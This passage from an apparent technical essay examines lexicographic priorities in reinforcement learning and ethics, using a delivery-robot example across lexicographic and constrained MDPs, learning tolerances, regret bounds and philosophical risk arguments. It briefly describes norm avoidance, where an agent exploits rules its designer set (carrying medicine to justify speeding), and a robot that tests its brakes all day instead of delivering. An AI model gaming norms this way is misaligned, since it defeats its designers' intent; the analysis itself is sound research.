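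For these cases, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means cutting off values beyond some limit. But if every round's reward is clipped to between −M and M, the immediate gain is at most 2M, while the proof's bound on the later loss is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2M when γ is ½ or more. Clipping all rounds equally therefore cannot satisfy the condition for such γ. A proof for realistic discount factors would need a better estimate of how one round affects the next. The same difficulty arises without scalar rewards, because a strict priority on total obedience also allows one violation now if it prevents two equally serious ones soon afterwards.

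If the lower criterion has no upper limit, R is infinite and there is no threshold. A designer might squash the criterion into a limited range, as the earlier formula y / (2(1 + |y|)) does. This preserves the order of sure outcomes but changes choices under risk. Ten parcels for certain score about 0.455, while an even chance of 30 or none scores about 0.242, although it delivers 15 on average. A robot with the squashed score therefore takes the certain ten, even if its operator wants the highest average number of parcels and so prefers the gamble.

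A Markov reward usually cannot even express the squashed total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with a discount factor of at least ½ rank all possible infinite histories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Squashing does not have this form. They note that the result can fail if only some histories can occur, for instance if the environment branches like a tree and the agent earns nothing more after reaching the end of a branch. The designer can then choose rewards that give each complete path its squashed total, but must know the environment in detail, and the same rewards may produce different behaviour in another environment.

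## Rewards as ranked vectors

A designer who cannot find a large enough priority weight can instead give the robot a separate reward for each criterion and have it compare expected returns lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues call an MDP with such rewards a lexicographic MDP and work out which preferences lead to one.

In their model, the environment produces events instead of rewards. An event can be anything that matters to the operator, such as a delivery, an injury or a minute's delay. The operator's preferences over lotteries on finite sequences of events satisfy Hausner's axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence. They also satisfy memorylessness, which allows only two kinds of event. An ordinary event leaves the operator's ranking of everything that might follow unchanged, while a terminal event makes the operator indifferent to whatever follows.

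Provided that finitely many entries are enough, preferences meet these conditions exactly when they have a vector utility u with

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here e is an event, τ is a sequence of events, and e·τ is e followed by τ. The vector r(e) contains one reward for each criterion, and Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. Γ(e) is a lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries if e is an ordinary event, and zero if e is terminal.

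The equation follows from Hausner's theorem. For an ordinary event e, suppose we score every sequence τ by u(e·τ) instead of u(τ). By memorylessness, the new scores represent the same preferences as the old ones. Two vector utilities for the same preferences can differ only by multiplication by a triangular matrix and addition of a fixed vector, which here are Γ(e) and r(e). If e is terminal, u(e·τ) is the same for every τ, so r(e) is the whole utility.

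With two criteria, the equation becomes

u₁(e·τ) = r₁ + γ₁₁u₁(τ)
u₂(e·τ) = r₂ + γ₂₁u₁(τ) + γ₂₂u₂(τ).

Each criterion has its own discount factor, which may vary from event to event. The γ₂₁ term lets later results on the higher criterion change the total for the lower one. Earlier work, including Skalse and colleagues', usually omits this term. If the preferences also satisfy Bowling and colleagues' axiom about time, with the same factor for every event, the matrix reduces to a single discount factor for all criteria.

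### One infinitely bad outcome

Under the conditions of the two-entry theorem (Safety First for injuries, and continuity over safe outcomes), an injury again has utility (−1, 0), and an ordinary event with reward r and discount factor γ follows the rule

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r + γu₂(τ)).

The first entry of a policy's expected utility is minus its chance of injury. The second is its expected return, counting only the rounds that end without an injury.

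In the matrix, γ₁₁ is 1 and γ₂₁ equals r. The safety factor γ₁₁ has to be 1 because an ordinary event followed by an injury is still an injury, with a first entry of −1. An injury therefore counts the same whenever it happens, so an operator with these preferences cannot apply one discount factor below 1 to both criteria.

The γ₂₁ term cancels the rewards that the robot collected before an injury. Suppose the robot has ten parcels to deliver and a road to cross, with a 10% chance of injuring someone as it crosses. Without discounting, the parcels are worth 9 in expectation whether the robot delivers them before or after crossing. Without the term, they would be worth 10 if delivered before and 9 if delivered after, so the robot would rush to deliver them before taking the risk. That would suit an operator who still values parcels delivered on a day when someone is hurt, but it conflicts with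 the assumption that all injuries are equally bad.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the two entries with a small map on which the agent makes four moves. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 0.1 chance of an unsafe outcome, and the grey states offer rewards. From the green state, the best plan is to go left, which is safer but gives up high rewards on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the best plan is to go right for the higher rewards.

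A similar map with invented rewards shows the arithmetic. The robot makes four moves in a town where leaving any crossing carries a 0.1 chance of an injury. Once it reaches a street, each later move earns 1 if the street is quiet and 10 if it is busy, without risk. From the market crossing, the quiet street is one move to the left, and the busy street is to the right, beyond a second crossing. From the station crossing, both streets are one move away.

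| Start and direction | Chance of no injury | Reward if safe | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, left | 0.9 | 3 | (−0.1, 2.7) |
| Market, right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 20 | (−0.19, 16.2) |
| Station, left | 0.9 | 3 | (−0.1, 2.7) |
| Station, right | 0.9 | 30 | (−0.1, 27) |

The robot goes left from the market and right from the station. A priority weight above 150 would lead to the same choices in this town, since going right from the market gains 13.5 in expected reward and loses 0.09 in safety. The vectors give the correct choices without anyone calculating that threshold.

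### Which policies are optimal

A finite MDP with a scalar reward and a discount factor below 1 always has a deterministic, stationary policy (its action depends only on the current state) that is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that finite lexicographic MDPs also have such a policy if every diagonal entry of every Γ(e) is below 1.

The proof solves one criterion at a time. Considering only the highest criterion gives an ordinary MDP, and in each state we keep only the actions that are best for it. All policies that use only these actions tie on the highest criterion, so the γ₂₁ term contributes the same amount under all of them and we can treat it as part of the reward for the next criterion. This gives another ordinary MDP with fewer actions, and we repeat this for each remaining criterion.

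Because of the condition on the diagonal, the theorem does not cover the case that motivates the paper, in which one outcome is infinitely bad and the safety factor is therefore exactly 1 for every ordinary event. It also does not cover any other task with an undiscounted criterion.

Part of the gap is easy to close. If the number of moves is fixed, as on the four-move map, we can work backwards from the last move, and the best action depends only on the current state and the number of moves left. If the round can go on forever, safety needs a different argument. Each state has a lowest achievable chance of injury. If the robot always takes actions that keep this figure unchanged on average, its actual chance of injury cannot exceed the figure for its starting state. All such policies therefore tie on safety, and the rest of the proof still holds if the second criterion has a discount factor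 below 1.

The theorem can fail if the highest criterion is the chance of eventually reaching a goal. Suppose the robot stands next to a customer's door. Delivering the parcel uses one unit of battery and waiting uses none. The operator's first criterion is the undiscounted chance that the parcel ever arrives, and the second is to use as little battery as possible, with a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted battery use is 1 if the robot delivers now, 0.9 if it delivers after one step, and about 0.35 if it delivers after ten. Waiting another step always improves the second criterion and leaves the first unchanged, but if the robot waits forever, the parcel never arrives, so no policy is optimal.

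Discounting the first criterion would solve this problem, because any delay would then lower the robot's score on it. But discounting would also make later injuries count for less, which the operator does not want.

### Constrained MDPs

Engineers more often handle safety with a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one expected return while keeping others above fixed limits. For example, an operator might ask for as many parcels as possible with at most one injury per 10,000 rounds. Skalse and colleagues point out that setting a limit requires knowing something about how safe the robot can be. If the best it can do in a busy town is one injury per 5,000 rounds, no policy meets the limit. In a quiet town where it could avoid injuries altogether, it may cause injuries up to the limit in order to deliver more parcels. A lexicographic robot that ranks safety first minimises the risk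 of injury in both towns.

The optimal policies of constrained MDPs are also less convenient. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state example, adapted here to the robot. On the left bank of a river, the robot can stay, which scores 0 for both deliveries and safety, or cross, which scores 1 for deliveries and −1 for safety. On the right bank it can only stay, which scores 1 for both. Only the first step counts, and the average safety score must be at least 0.

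If the robot starts on the left bank 75% of the time, the best policy is to cross with probability 1/3, which gives an average safety score of 0 and an average delivery score of 0.5. Never crossing would give a delivery score of only 0.25, and always crossing would break the safety limit. If the robot starts on the left bank 60% of the time, it should cross with probability 2/3, and if it always starts there, it should never cross. The best action on the left bank depends on how often the robot starts on the right bank, because safe starts there offset risky crossings from the left. In a lexicographic MDP that ranks safety above delivery, the robot never crosses, however often it starts on either bank.

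A weighted sum does not solve the constrained problem either. Crossing scores higher than staying if the weight on safety is below 1, and lower if it is above 1. When the weight is exactly 1, every probability of crossing gets the same score, so the reward gives the robot no reason to choose 1/3.

A designer might rule out randomised policies because they are hard to explain to the people affected. Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is then NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. The proof converts a known hard problem, finding a round trip that visits each of N places exactly once, into a constrained MDP. The robot earns 1 each time it leaves the depot, and the limits require its discounted return to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy achieves this only if it first returns to the depot after exactly N steps, having visited every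 place on the way. A discounted lexicographic MDP is much easier to solve, because it only requires solving one ordinary MDP per criterion.

These differences arise because constrained MDPs violate independence as well as continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an agent that twice chooses left (L) or right (R). It must maximise a base reward while keeping the expected total of a second reward at or above zero.

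| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even chance of RL or RR averages 0.5 on the base reward and 0 on the second, so it meets the limit. It is better than getting LL for certain, which does not. If we mix each option half and half with RR, the first mixture averages 0.25 on the base reward and 0.5 on the second, while the mixture with LL averages 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with LL is now better because its base reward is higher. This reversal violates independence, which requires the preference to stay the same when both options are mixed with RR in the same proportion.

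To show that continuity fails, we need an option that breaks the limit. Bowling and colleagues use RR, which meets the limit, but their example works if LR replaces it. The best option is an even chance of RL or RR, the middle option is an even chance of LR or RR, which averages 0 on both rewards, and the worst is LR for certain. Any mixture of the best option with LR breaks the limit, however small the share of LR, so no mixture is exactly as good as the middle option.

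Lexicographic MDPs violate only the continuity axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that the simple optimal policies of ordinary MDPs do not depend on this axiom. They also cite a 2024 result by Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup that, in tree-shaped environments, a slightly weaker form of independence is enough to guarantee a stationary policy that is optimal from every start.

### Why learners need a tolerance

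The proof for lexicographic MDPs keeps exactly the actions that tie for best, which is possible when we know all the probabilities. A learning program has to estimate the probabilities, so its estimates of the actions' values almost never tie.

Suppose a robot must choose between two routes that each carry a 1% chance of injury, and one of them delivers more parcels. The robot tries each route 10,000 times in a simulator and counts about 100 injuries on each. The two counts are exactly equal only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, under a strict comparison, the robot picks whichever route happened to have fewer injuries, regardless of parcels. It therefore picks the better route only about 51% of the time. More data makes this worse, because with a million trials per route the counts are equal only about 0.3% of the time.

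Learning programs therefore need a tolerance. With 10,000 trials, the estimated risks typically differ by about 0.0014, so a robot with a tolerance of 0.005 treats the two routes as tied more than 99.9% of the time and correctly chooses between them by parcels. But it will also accept a route that causes up to about one more injury per 200 rounds. Halving the tolerance while keeping the same reliability takes four times as many trials.

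A tolerance for errors in the estimates has the same effect on a single choice as slack, which is the amount of the higher criterion that the designer is willing to give up. But a tolerance can shrink as the data improves. If it shrinks more slowly than the errors, it eventually falls below every real difference between the actions while still covering the errors. Slack stays fixed, and it can make choices inconsistent.

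Small losses also add up over a sequence of decisions. Skalse and colleagues prove that with a tolerance of τ for each decision, the loss on the highest criterion is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001, this is 0.1, a hundred times the tolerance. For an undiscounted criterion such as the chance of injury, the bound is τ times the number of decisions. A robot that makes 100 crossings with a tolerance of 0.001 at each could increase its chance of injuring someone by as much as 0.1.

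The same bound of τ/(1 − γ) holds for the second criterion, but not for the third. An action that passes the first criterion only because of the tolerance may score so high on the second that the truly best action falls outside the tolerance there and is eliminated before the comparison on the third.

### Algorithms for ranked objectives

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed a learning algorithm for ranked criteria in 1998 and gave conditions under which the standard results on stationary policies carry over. In 2015, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib proposed a version of value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. They proved that their version converges if every criterion has some slack.

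Skalse and colleagues (2022) adapted modern learning methods to ranked criteria. Their first family of algorithms filters the actions available in each state. It keeps those whose estimated value on the first criterion is within a tolerance τ of the best, then, among these, those within τ of the best on the second criterion, and so on. The same filter is used to update the estimates, so an action's value on a lower criterion is estimated as if the robot will continue to respect the higher ones. The 1998 algorithm is the special case in which τ is 0.

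The guarantee of an optimal policy requires a positive τ smaller than every difference in value between two actions. Taken literally, this condition excludes every environment in which two actions tie, because their difference is 0. But the lower criteria matter only when actions tie. The condition makes sense if it refers only to nonzero differences.

Their second family adjusts the policy directly. The program first improves the policy on the highest criterion, then on the next, with the constraint that performance on the first falls no more than τ below the level it has reached. Each update follows a weighted sum of the criteria, but the program changes the weights as it learns. If performance on a higher criterion drops too far, the program raises that criterion's weight until performance recovers. This is compatible with the theorems against scalar rewards, which rule out a fixed weight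 for all purposes but not weights that adapt to the environment. *LPPG-RL* (2025) computes a separate update for each ranked subtask, then projects these onto a direction that respects the order of priority.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, are more critical of earlier methods, which they describe as heuristics without guarantees. They argue that the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow, does not apply to these methods, and they report that some of them fail to reach the goal. The equation does not apply because of the thresholds. If all returns above some threshold count as equal, the best action depends on how much reward the agent has already collected as well as on its current state. A purely lexicographic comparison of discounted returns does not have this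 problem, so the criticism is compatible with the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues, which relies on this kind of equation.

Adding information to the state can sometimes restore the equation. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) allows the highest criterion to be the worst cost at any single step, instead of a sum. This suits an operator who cares most about how close the robot comes to a pedestrian. The algorithm adds the worst cost so far to the state, computes the best expected value of the final worst cost, and keeps every action whose value is within a small slack ε of it. It then optimises the next criterion using only those actions.

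Most of these methods aim for a safe policy at the end of training, and Skalse and colleagues state that theirs do not guarantee safety during training. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by learning only from data already collected. The method ranks safety above reward and is intended for physical systems in which a safety violation during training is unacceptable.

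Ranked objectives also appear in work on agents that follow social and legal norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trains agents supervised by programs called advisers, which weigh arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. He tests lexicographic action selection and a variant called δ-lexicographic selection in simulated taxi driving. He also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to exploit the norms in ways its designer did not intend. For example, a robot allowed to exceed walking speed when it carries urgent medicine might learn to pick up a box of medicine before every round. Giving compliance strict priority does not prevent this, because the robot never breaks the norm.

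### Guarantees on regret

Another line of research measures how much a learner loses while it is learning. Much of it concerns bandit problems. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward for that arm only. Its regret on a criterion is its total shortfall on that criterion compared with choosing the lexicographically best arm every time.

In *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, Hüyük and Tekin (2019) proved that if the learner knows what the best arm achieves on each criterion, its expected regret never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it plays. Without this knowledge, regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For rewards that depend linearly on d features of each arm, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025) reduced the regret over T rounds to roughly d√T in *Multiple Trade-offs*, close to the best possible. At that rate, playing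 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to a tenth.

Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, then extended such guarantees from bandits to MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. They present their algorithm as the first with a proven regret bound for reinforcement learning with several objectives. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

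*Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) treats arms that combine two groups of features, such as a flight paired with a hotel. Its algorithm goes through the criteria in order and keeps only the arms that are still competitive on all the higher ones. It updates its estimates incrementally instead of reprocessing all past data in every round, so the total computation for updates grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, instead of T².

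Their guarantee depends on an assumption about trade-offs. There must be a number w such that, compared with the lexicographically best arm, no arm gains more on a lower criterion than w times its largest loss on a higher one. The regret bound for the i-th criterion is then proportional to

1 + w + w² + … + wⁱ⁻¹.

The bound in the 2025 paper on MDPs contains the same factor, which can be very large when one of the criteria is safety. Suppose a robot can either stay in the depot or deliver 50 parcels with a 0.0001 chance of an injury. If we scale both criteria to run from 0 to 1, delivering gains 1 on parcels and loses 0.0001 on safety, so w is at least 10,000. The factor is then 1 for safety and at least 10,001 for parcels.

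The trade-off assumption can also speed up learning. If one arm delivers far more parcels than the best arm, that arm must be noticeably less safe, so the learner can learn about safety by counting parcels. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) presents an algorithm that uses feedback on all the criteria and needs less data than the theoretical minimum for learning from the highest-ranked criterion alone.

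With two criteria, the same assumption guarantees that a large enough priority weight exists. If no arm can gain more on the lower criterion than w times what it loses on the higher one, any weight above w on the higher criterion gives the lexicographically best arm the highest weighted score. Xue, Cheng and colleagues include a weighted-sum algorithm as a baseline, and their lexicographic algorithm has a better regret bound and takes less computing time. These guarantees therefore apply to problems in which a scalar reward could also have selected the best arm. They do not cover cases like the region with the circular edge, where the gain in deliveries per unit of lost safety has no upper limit, so no finite w exists.

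## Whether strict priority is reasonable

Ranked vectors let a designer give one criterion strict priority without finding a large enough weight. Strict priority has strong appeal in simple cases. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) discusses the view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as the death of one innocent person, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called obviously true. But this view compares outcomes that are certain, and many people who hold it would also drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, although any drive carries a tiny risk of killing someone.

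### Continuity as a requirement of reason

Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10, however small the risk. But they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and so accept a tiny chance of being hit by a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example in defence of the continuity axiom, since people who reject the axiom in words seem to follow it in practice.

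In the example, what people say conflicts with what they do, and they could resolve the conflict by changing either one. Someone who concluded that they should have left the money in the road would violate continuity without contradicting themselves, so it would take a further argument to show that they are irrational.

An ordinary money pump does not show that strict priority is unreasonable. Strict priority satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, so the robot's operator follows the plan they would have made at the start, and no series of trades leaves them worse off for certain. But a trader can come close to exploiting them. Suppose the robot is about to deliver ten parcels with a one-in-a-trillion chance of injuring someone. The operator would give up all ten parcels to remove that risk, and would do the same if the risk were a thousand times smaller. The trader thus gets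 ten parcels in exchange for almost nothing. But the operator denies that removing the risk is worth almost nothing, so the argument mainly persuades people who already believe that no outcome is infinitely worse than another.

Smith objects to the comparison between the street and the gamble. A fatal accident on an ordinary trip would need a special explanation, such as brake failure or a driver who lost consciousness. If death is one of the possible outcomes of a lottery, drawing it needs no such explanation. A person might therefore accept the first risk and refuse the second, even if the two are equally probable. Expected utility theory cannot represent this difference, so Smith thinks relying on the theory to defend continuity is circular.

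Russell finds strong arguments for independence, including its countable version, but not for continuity, which he suggests may be "merely a technically convenient simplification". *VNM expected utility theory* proposes applying the axioms only within a given context, so that continuity limits which preferences a model describes without implying that anyone who violates it is irrational. If the possible outcomes are socks and ice cream, a person can count as preferring green socks to red ones. If the outcomes also include immortality and human extinction, the same person counts as indifferent between the socks, meaning only that they would not give up any chance of the important outcomes to get the green pair.

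### When exact ties disappear

Someone can accept that strict priority is consistent and still object that it leads to terrible choices. Almost every act carries some risk of serious harm, and two acts hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the number of parcels would almost never affect the delivery robot's choice of route. If staying in the depot were safer than every route, the robot would never leave. If it could make the town slightly safer by clearing broken glass from the pavements, it would do that all day instead of delivering parcels.

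Smith uses the trip to the pharmacy to show the same problem. Let a death have the utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), and suppose the drive has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a death. The drive then scores (−0.0000001, 0), which ranks below leaving the friend with a headache. It would also rank below leaving a million people with headaches, which scores (0, −1,000,000).

*VNM expected utility theory* accepts that the lower criterion almost never counts. As long as the options might differ on the higher criterion, a person with a strict priority should keep thinking about which is better on it. The essay's most plausible exception is someone bidding in the last seconds of two simultaneous online auctions for socks, with no time left to work out which colour would do more for their chances of immortality. The essay presents this as reassuring, because it means that a single real-valued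 utility is nearly always enough. But it is a problem for an operator who chose ranked criteria to get both safety and deliveries.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who believes in a strict priority must choose one of three attitudes to risk. The priority can apply whenever there is any chance of violating the higher requirement, only when a violation is certain, or only when its probability exceeds some threshold.

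Huemer's first example is an absolute duty to keep promises. Any act might break a forgotten promise, so if every positive probability counts, every act is wrong. Ranking acts by risk avoids this verdict, since a person can still choose the least risky act, but guarding against forgotten promises would then take over that person's life. Another example comes from Derek Parfit, who suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing Mozart's music. Nearly anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if a donor pays for their training, so if every chance counts, all charitable donations should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. The priority never applies if only certainty counts, because no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece.

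### Thresholds and repeated risks

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a serious problem for a threshold, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. In their example, a skier is about to cause several deaths, and the only way to save the victims is to shoot the skier. They assume an absolute rule against killing a skier who is not doing this on purpose, but it is unclear whether this skier is.

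Suppose the rule applies only if the chance that the skier is innocent exceeds 10%, and there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier is permissible, whether or not the other is shot. But shooting both is forbidden, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then 1 − 0.91², or about 17%.

Huemer objects that two acts should be permissible together if each is permissible whether or not one does the other. This principle does not apply if cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, because whether one should cut the red wire depends on whether one cuts the blue one. The skiers, however, are on different slopes, so shooting one does not affect what happens on the other.

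The problem also arises when the priority requires people to act. Suppose two artists each need $10,000 to continue their work, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. Considered separately, each gift is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But together the gifts are likely enough to produce a masterpiece that the donor should make both.

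Patrick Hawley replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. As Huemer understands the reply, the threshold should apply to a person's whole sequence of acts, so shooting the second skier is wrong if one has already shot the first. Huemer answers with an example about criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, which is 1 in 10,000 if the threshold is 10%. If the chance is just below this limit in each of a million convictions, about 100 innocent people go to prison. The chance of punishing at least one innocent person is then almost 100%, so the rule forbids the whole system.

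It is also unclear whose earlier acts should count. If other juries' verdicts count, the required standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If only a juror's own verdicts count, someone who has served before may need stronger evidence than a first-time juror on the same jury.

Such a risk budget is less strange for a robot, whose designer can keep a complete record. But with a one-in-a-million risk per round and a lifetime budget of one in a thousand, the robot can make only about 1,000 rounds before it has to stay in the depot for good. If the designer renews the budget every month, the robot can continue, but the total risk eventually exceeds any limit below certainty.

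Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed limiting the risk to each individual instead. Courts may then operate even though they will certainly convict some innocent people, as long as no particular person faces too high a risk of wrongful punishment. Huemer replies with an example in which the limit is again 10% and a soldier has three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many more lives than it takes.

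- The soldier can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are all innocent with probability 10% and all combatants otherwise.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

The rule forbids the first option, because it exceeds the limit for one man. It allows the third, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying. If these were the only two options, the rule would require the soldier to destroy a city.

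Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give up strict priority. If a violation that is sure to occur has a finite weight W against an act, a violation with probability p has weight pW. This is the same as the finite penalty, which sets an exchange rate between the two criteria. Huemer notes that W can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, and he sees no evidence that favours an absolute rule over this moderate one.

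### Which risks to ignore

In *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), Chad Lee-Stronach argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. As Smith explains, the proposal combines ranked vectors with a threshold and ignores possible outcomes that fall below it. If a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy falls below the threshold, the drive scores (0, 0), which ranks above the headache's (0, −1). The threshold may depend on how much is at stake and how much time there is to decide.

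Smith points out that the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose someone ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5 million and wants to give a friend a painkiller from a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of which are deadly. If "the friend takes a deadly pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, so it counts. If taking each deadly pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so all ten are ignored.

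Combining outcomes that are equally bad does not solve the problem. Suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on. These outcomes are not equally bad, so they stay separate and are ignored. It would then be permissible to hand over a pill from this pile but not from the first, even though more lives are at stake. Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible is even worse. The probability of drawing each harmless pill is also only 1 in 10 million, so every outcome is ignored and nothing is left to calculate with.

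To prevent this, Lee-Stronach compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. At least one outcome then always remains, but which ones remain still depends on how the outcomes are divided. If all the harmless pills form a single outcome, each poisoned pill is about 10 million times less likely than that outcome and drops out. If each harmless pill is a separate outcome, each poisoned pill is as likely as each harmless one, so none drop out.

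Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation, rather than those that are improbable. In his example, someone spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of infection. The chance of infection in any particular second averages only about 1 in 4,500, but infection then would need no special explanation, so dividing the hour into seconds does not make the danger ignorable. Smith's rule also forbids handing over a pill drawn at random from a pile, even if only one in a billion is deadly, because drawing a deadly pill would need no special explanation. The rule permits the trip to the pharmacy because a fatal crash on a short drive in good conditions would need a special explanation.

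Under Smith's rules, the statement that at least one of several things happens is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. This also deals with the problem of repeated risks, but it has a serious drawback. Suppose a company's drivers make 10 million short trips, each with a 1-in-10-million chance of a fatal crash that would be abnormal enough to ignore. Then the company may also ignore the possibility of at least one such crash, although its probability is about 63%.

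Smith admits that his theory can allow a highly probable outcome to be ignored, and he calls this troubling. He suggests a more demanding threshold when the stakes are high. That would not help the company, because any threshold strict enough to count the 63% chance would also count the risk of each trip, and strict priority would then forbid every trip.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises another problem with combining strict priorities with ignoring small risks. Some philosophers hold that great lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. Barrington argues that if they also treat small probabilities as zero, they must accept the "Preposterous Conclusion" that, however many people are involved, it is better for all of them to face almost certain hell than almost certain heaven.

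### Slack

An operator can also ignore small differences in risk rather than small risks. Slack in learning algorithms works this way. Suppose the robot has three routes, and the operator treats two risks as tied if they differ by at most 1 injury per million rounds.

| Route | Injuries per million rounds | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0 | 1 |
| Park | 0.6 | 2 |
| Hill | 1.2 | 3 |

The canal and the park differ in risk by only 0.6, which counts as a tie, so the operator prefers the park because it is better for deliveries. The operator prefers the hill to the park for the same reason. But the canal and the hill differ in risk by 1.2, which does not count as a tie, so the operator prefers the canal to the hill because it is safer, and the three preferences form a cycle.

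No utility function can represent this cycle, whether its values are real numbers, ranked vectors or hyperreals, because the ordering of those values is transitive. A money pump could also return the operator to the canal with less money. If the operator compares two routes and then compares the winner with the third, any of the three can win, depending on which pair they compare first.

The cycle disappears if the operator measures slack from the safest available route, but then closing a route that the robot was not going to use can change its choice. With all three routes open, the canal and the park are within 1 of the lowest risk, and the robot takes the park because it allows more deliveries. If the canal path floods, the safest remaining route is the park, at 0.6, so the hill falls within the slack and the robot takes the hill instead.

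One defense of this is that the safest feasible option sets the standard of care, so choosing the hill is harder to excuse when a completely safe route exists. But then the operator has no fixed view on whether the hill's extra delivery is worth its extra risk, and anyone who controls the list of options can influence the answer.

Fixed bands avoid both problems. If risks from 0 up to 1 fall in one band and risks from 1 up to 2 in the next, the canal and the park tie on safety and the hill is worse. The ranking is then park, canal, hill, whichever routes are open. However, fixed bands treat risks near the edges arbitrarily, since 0.99 and 1.01 fall in different bands while 0 and 0.99 tie.

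Bands also violate independence. The operator prefers the canal to the hill, but suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out or stays safely in the depot. The toss halves the hill's risk to 0.6 and its average deliveries to 1.5, while the canal's figures become 0 and 0.5. Both risks are now in the lowest band, so the operator prefers the toss with the hill, which averages more deliveries. Bands bring back the ties that strict priority needs, but Hausner's theorem no longer applies to the resulting ranking of lotteries because it assumes independence.

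### Priorities that can be met for certain

The objection from vanishing ties is weaker if a person can be certain of meeting the higher criterion. Huemer considers this reply but doubts that it works for any widely held moral theory. His main example is the doctrine of double effect, in a version that forbids intentionally harming innocent people but may allow harm as a side effect. A pilot who attacks a military target may be certain that he does not intend to kill civilians, even though he cannot be certain that none will die.

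Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. Huemer thinks the doctrine could avoid this problem by covering only conscious intentions, but he raises another. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering could say that he did not intend to harm innocent people as such, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To condemn him, the doctrine must forbid intentionally harming people whom one has good reason to believe innocent. It must then specify how probable their innocence has to be, which brings back the choice between the three attitudes to risk.

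Machines offer better examples, because a designer can choose a criterion that the machine can check. Suppose the robot's first priority is to obey an instruction not to enter a certain street, and its map and steering are completely reliable. Hundreds of routes then tie exactly on that priority, and the robot chooses between them by deliveries. The shutdown instruction that Benavoli and colleagues put first works in the same way as long as the robot is sure to carry it out. They also suggest that a language model should give its developer's standing instructions strict priority over users' requests. This would work better for an instruction never to call a particular program than for one never to mislead anyone, because it is often uncertain whether an answer will mislead.

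Even a clear instruction causes trouble if the robot might fail to carry it out. Suppose the robot has a 99.99% chance of stopping when told to, and could raise this to 99.991% by spending the day testing its brakes. If the first criterion is the probability of obeying, it tests its brakes and delivers nothing. The designer could instead require only that the robot send its brakes the command to stop when told to. Options then often tie on the first criterion again, but that criterion gives the robot no reason to keep its brakes working.

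### Whether people hold strict priorities

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic experiment on lexicographic choice with slack. Its five gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, which made small differences hard to see. He expected people to choose by the prize between neighbouring gambles and by the chance of winning between distant ones, which produces the same kind of cycle as the three routes.

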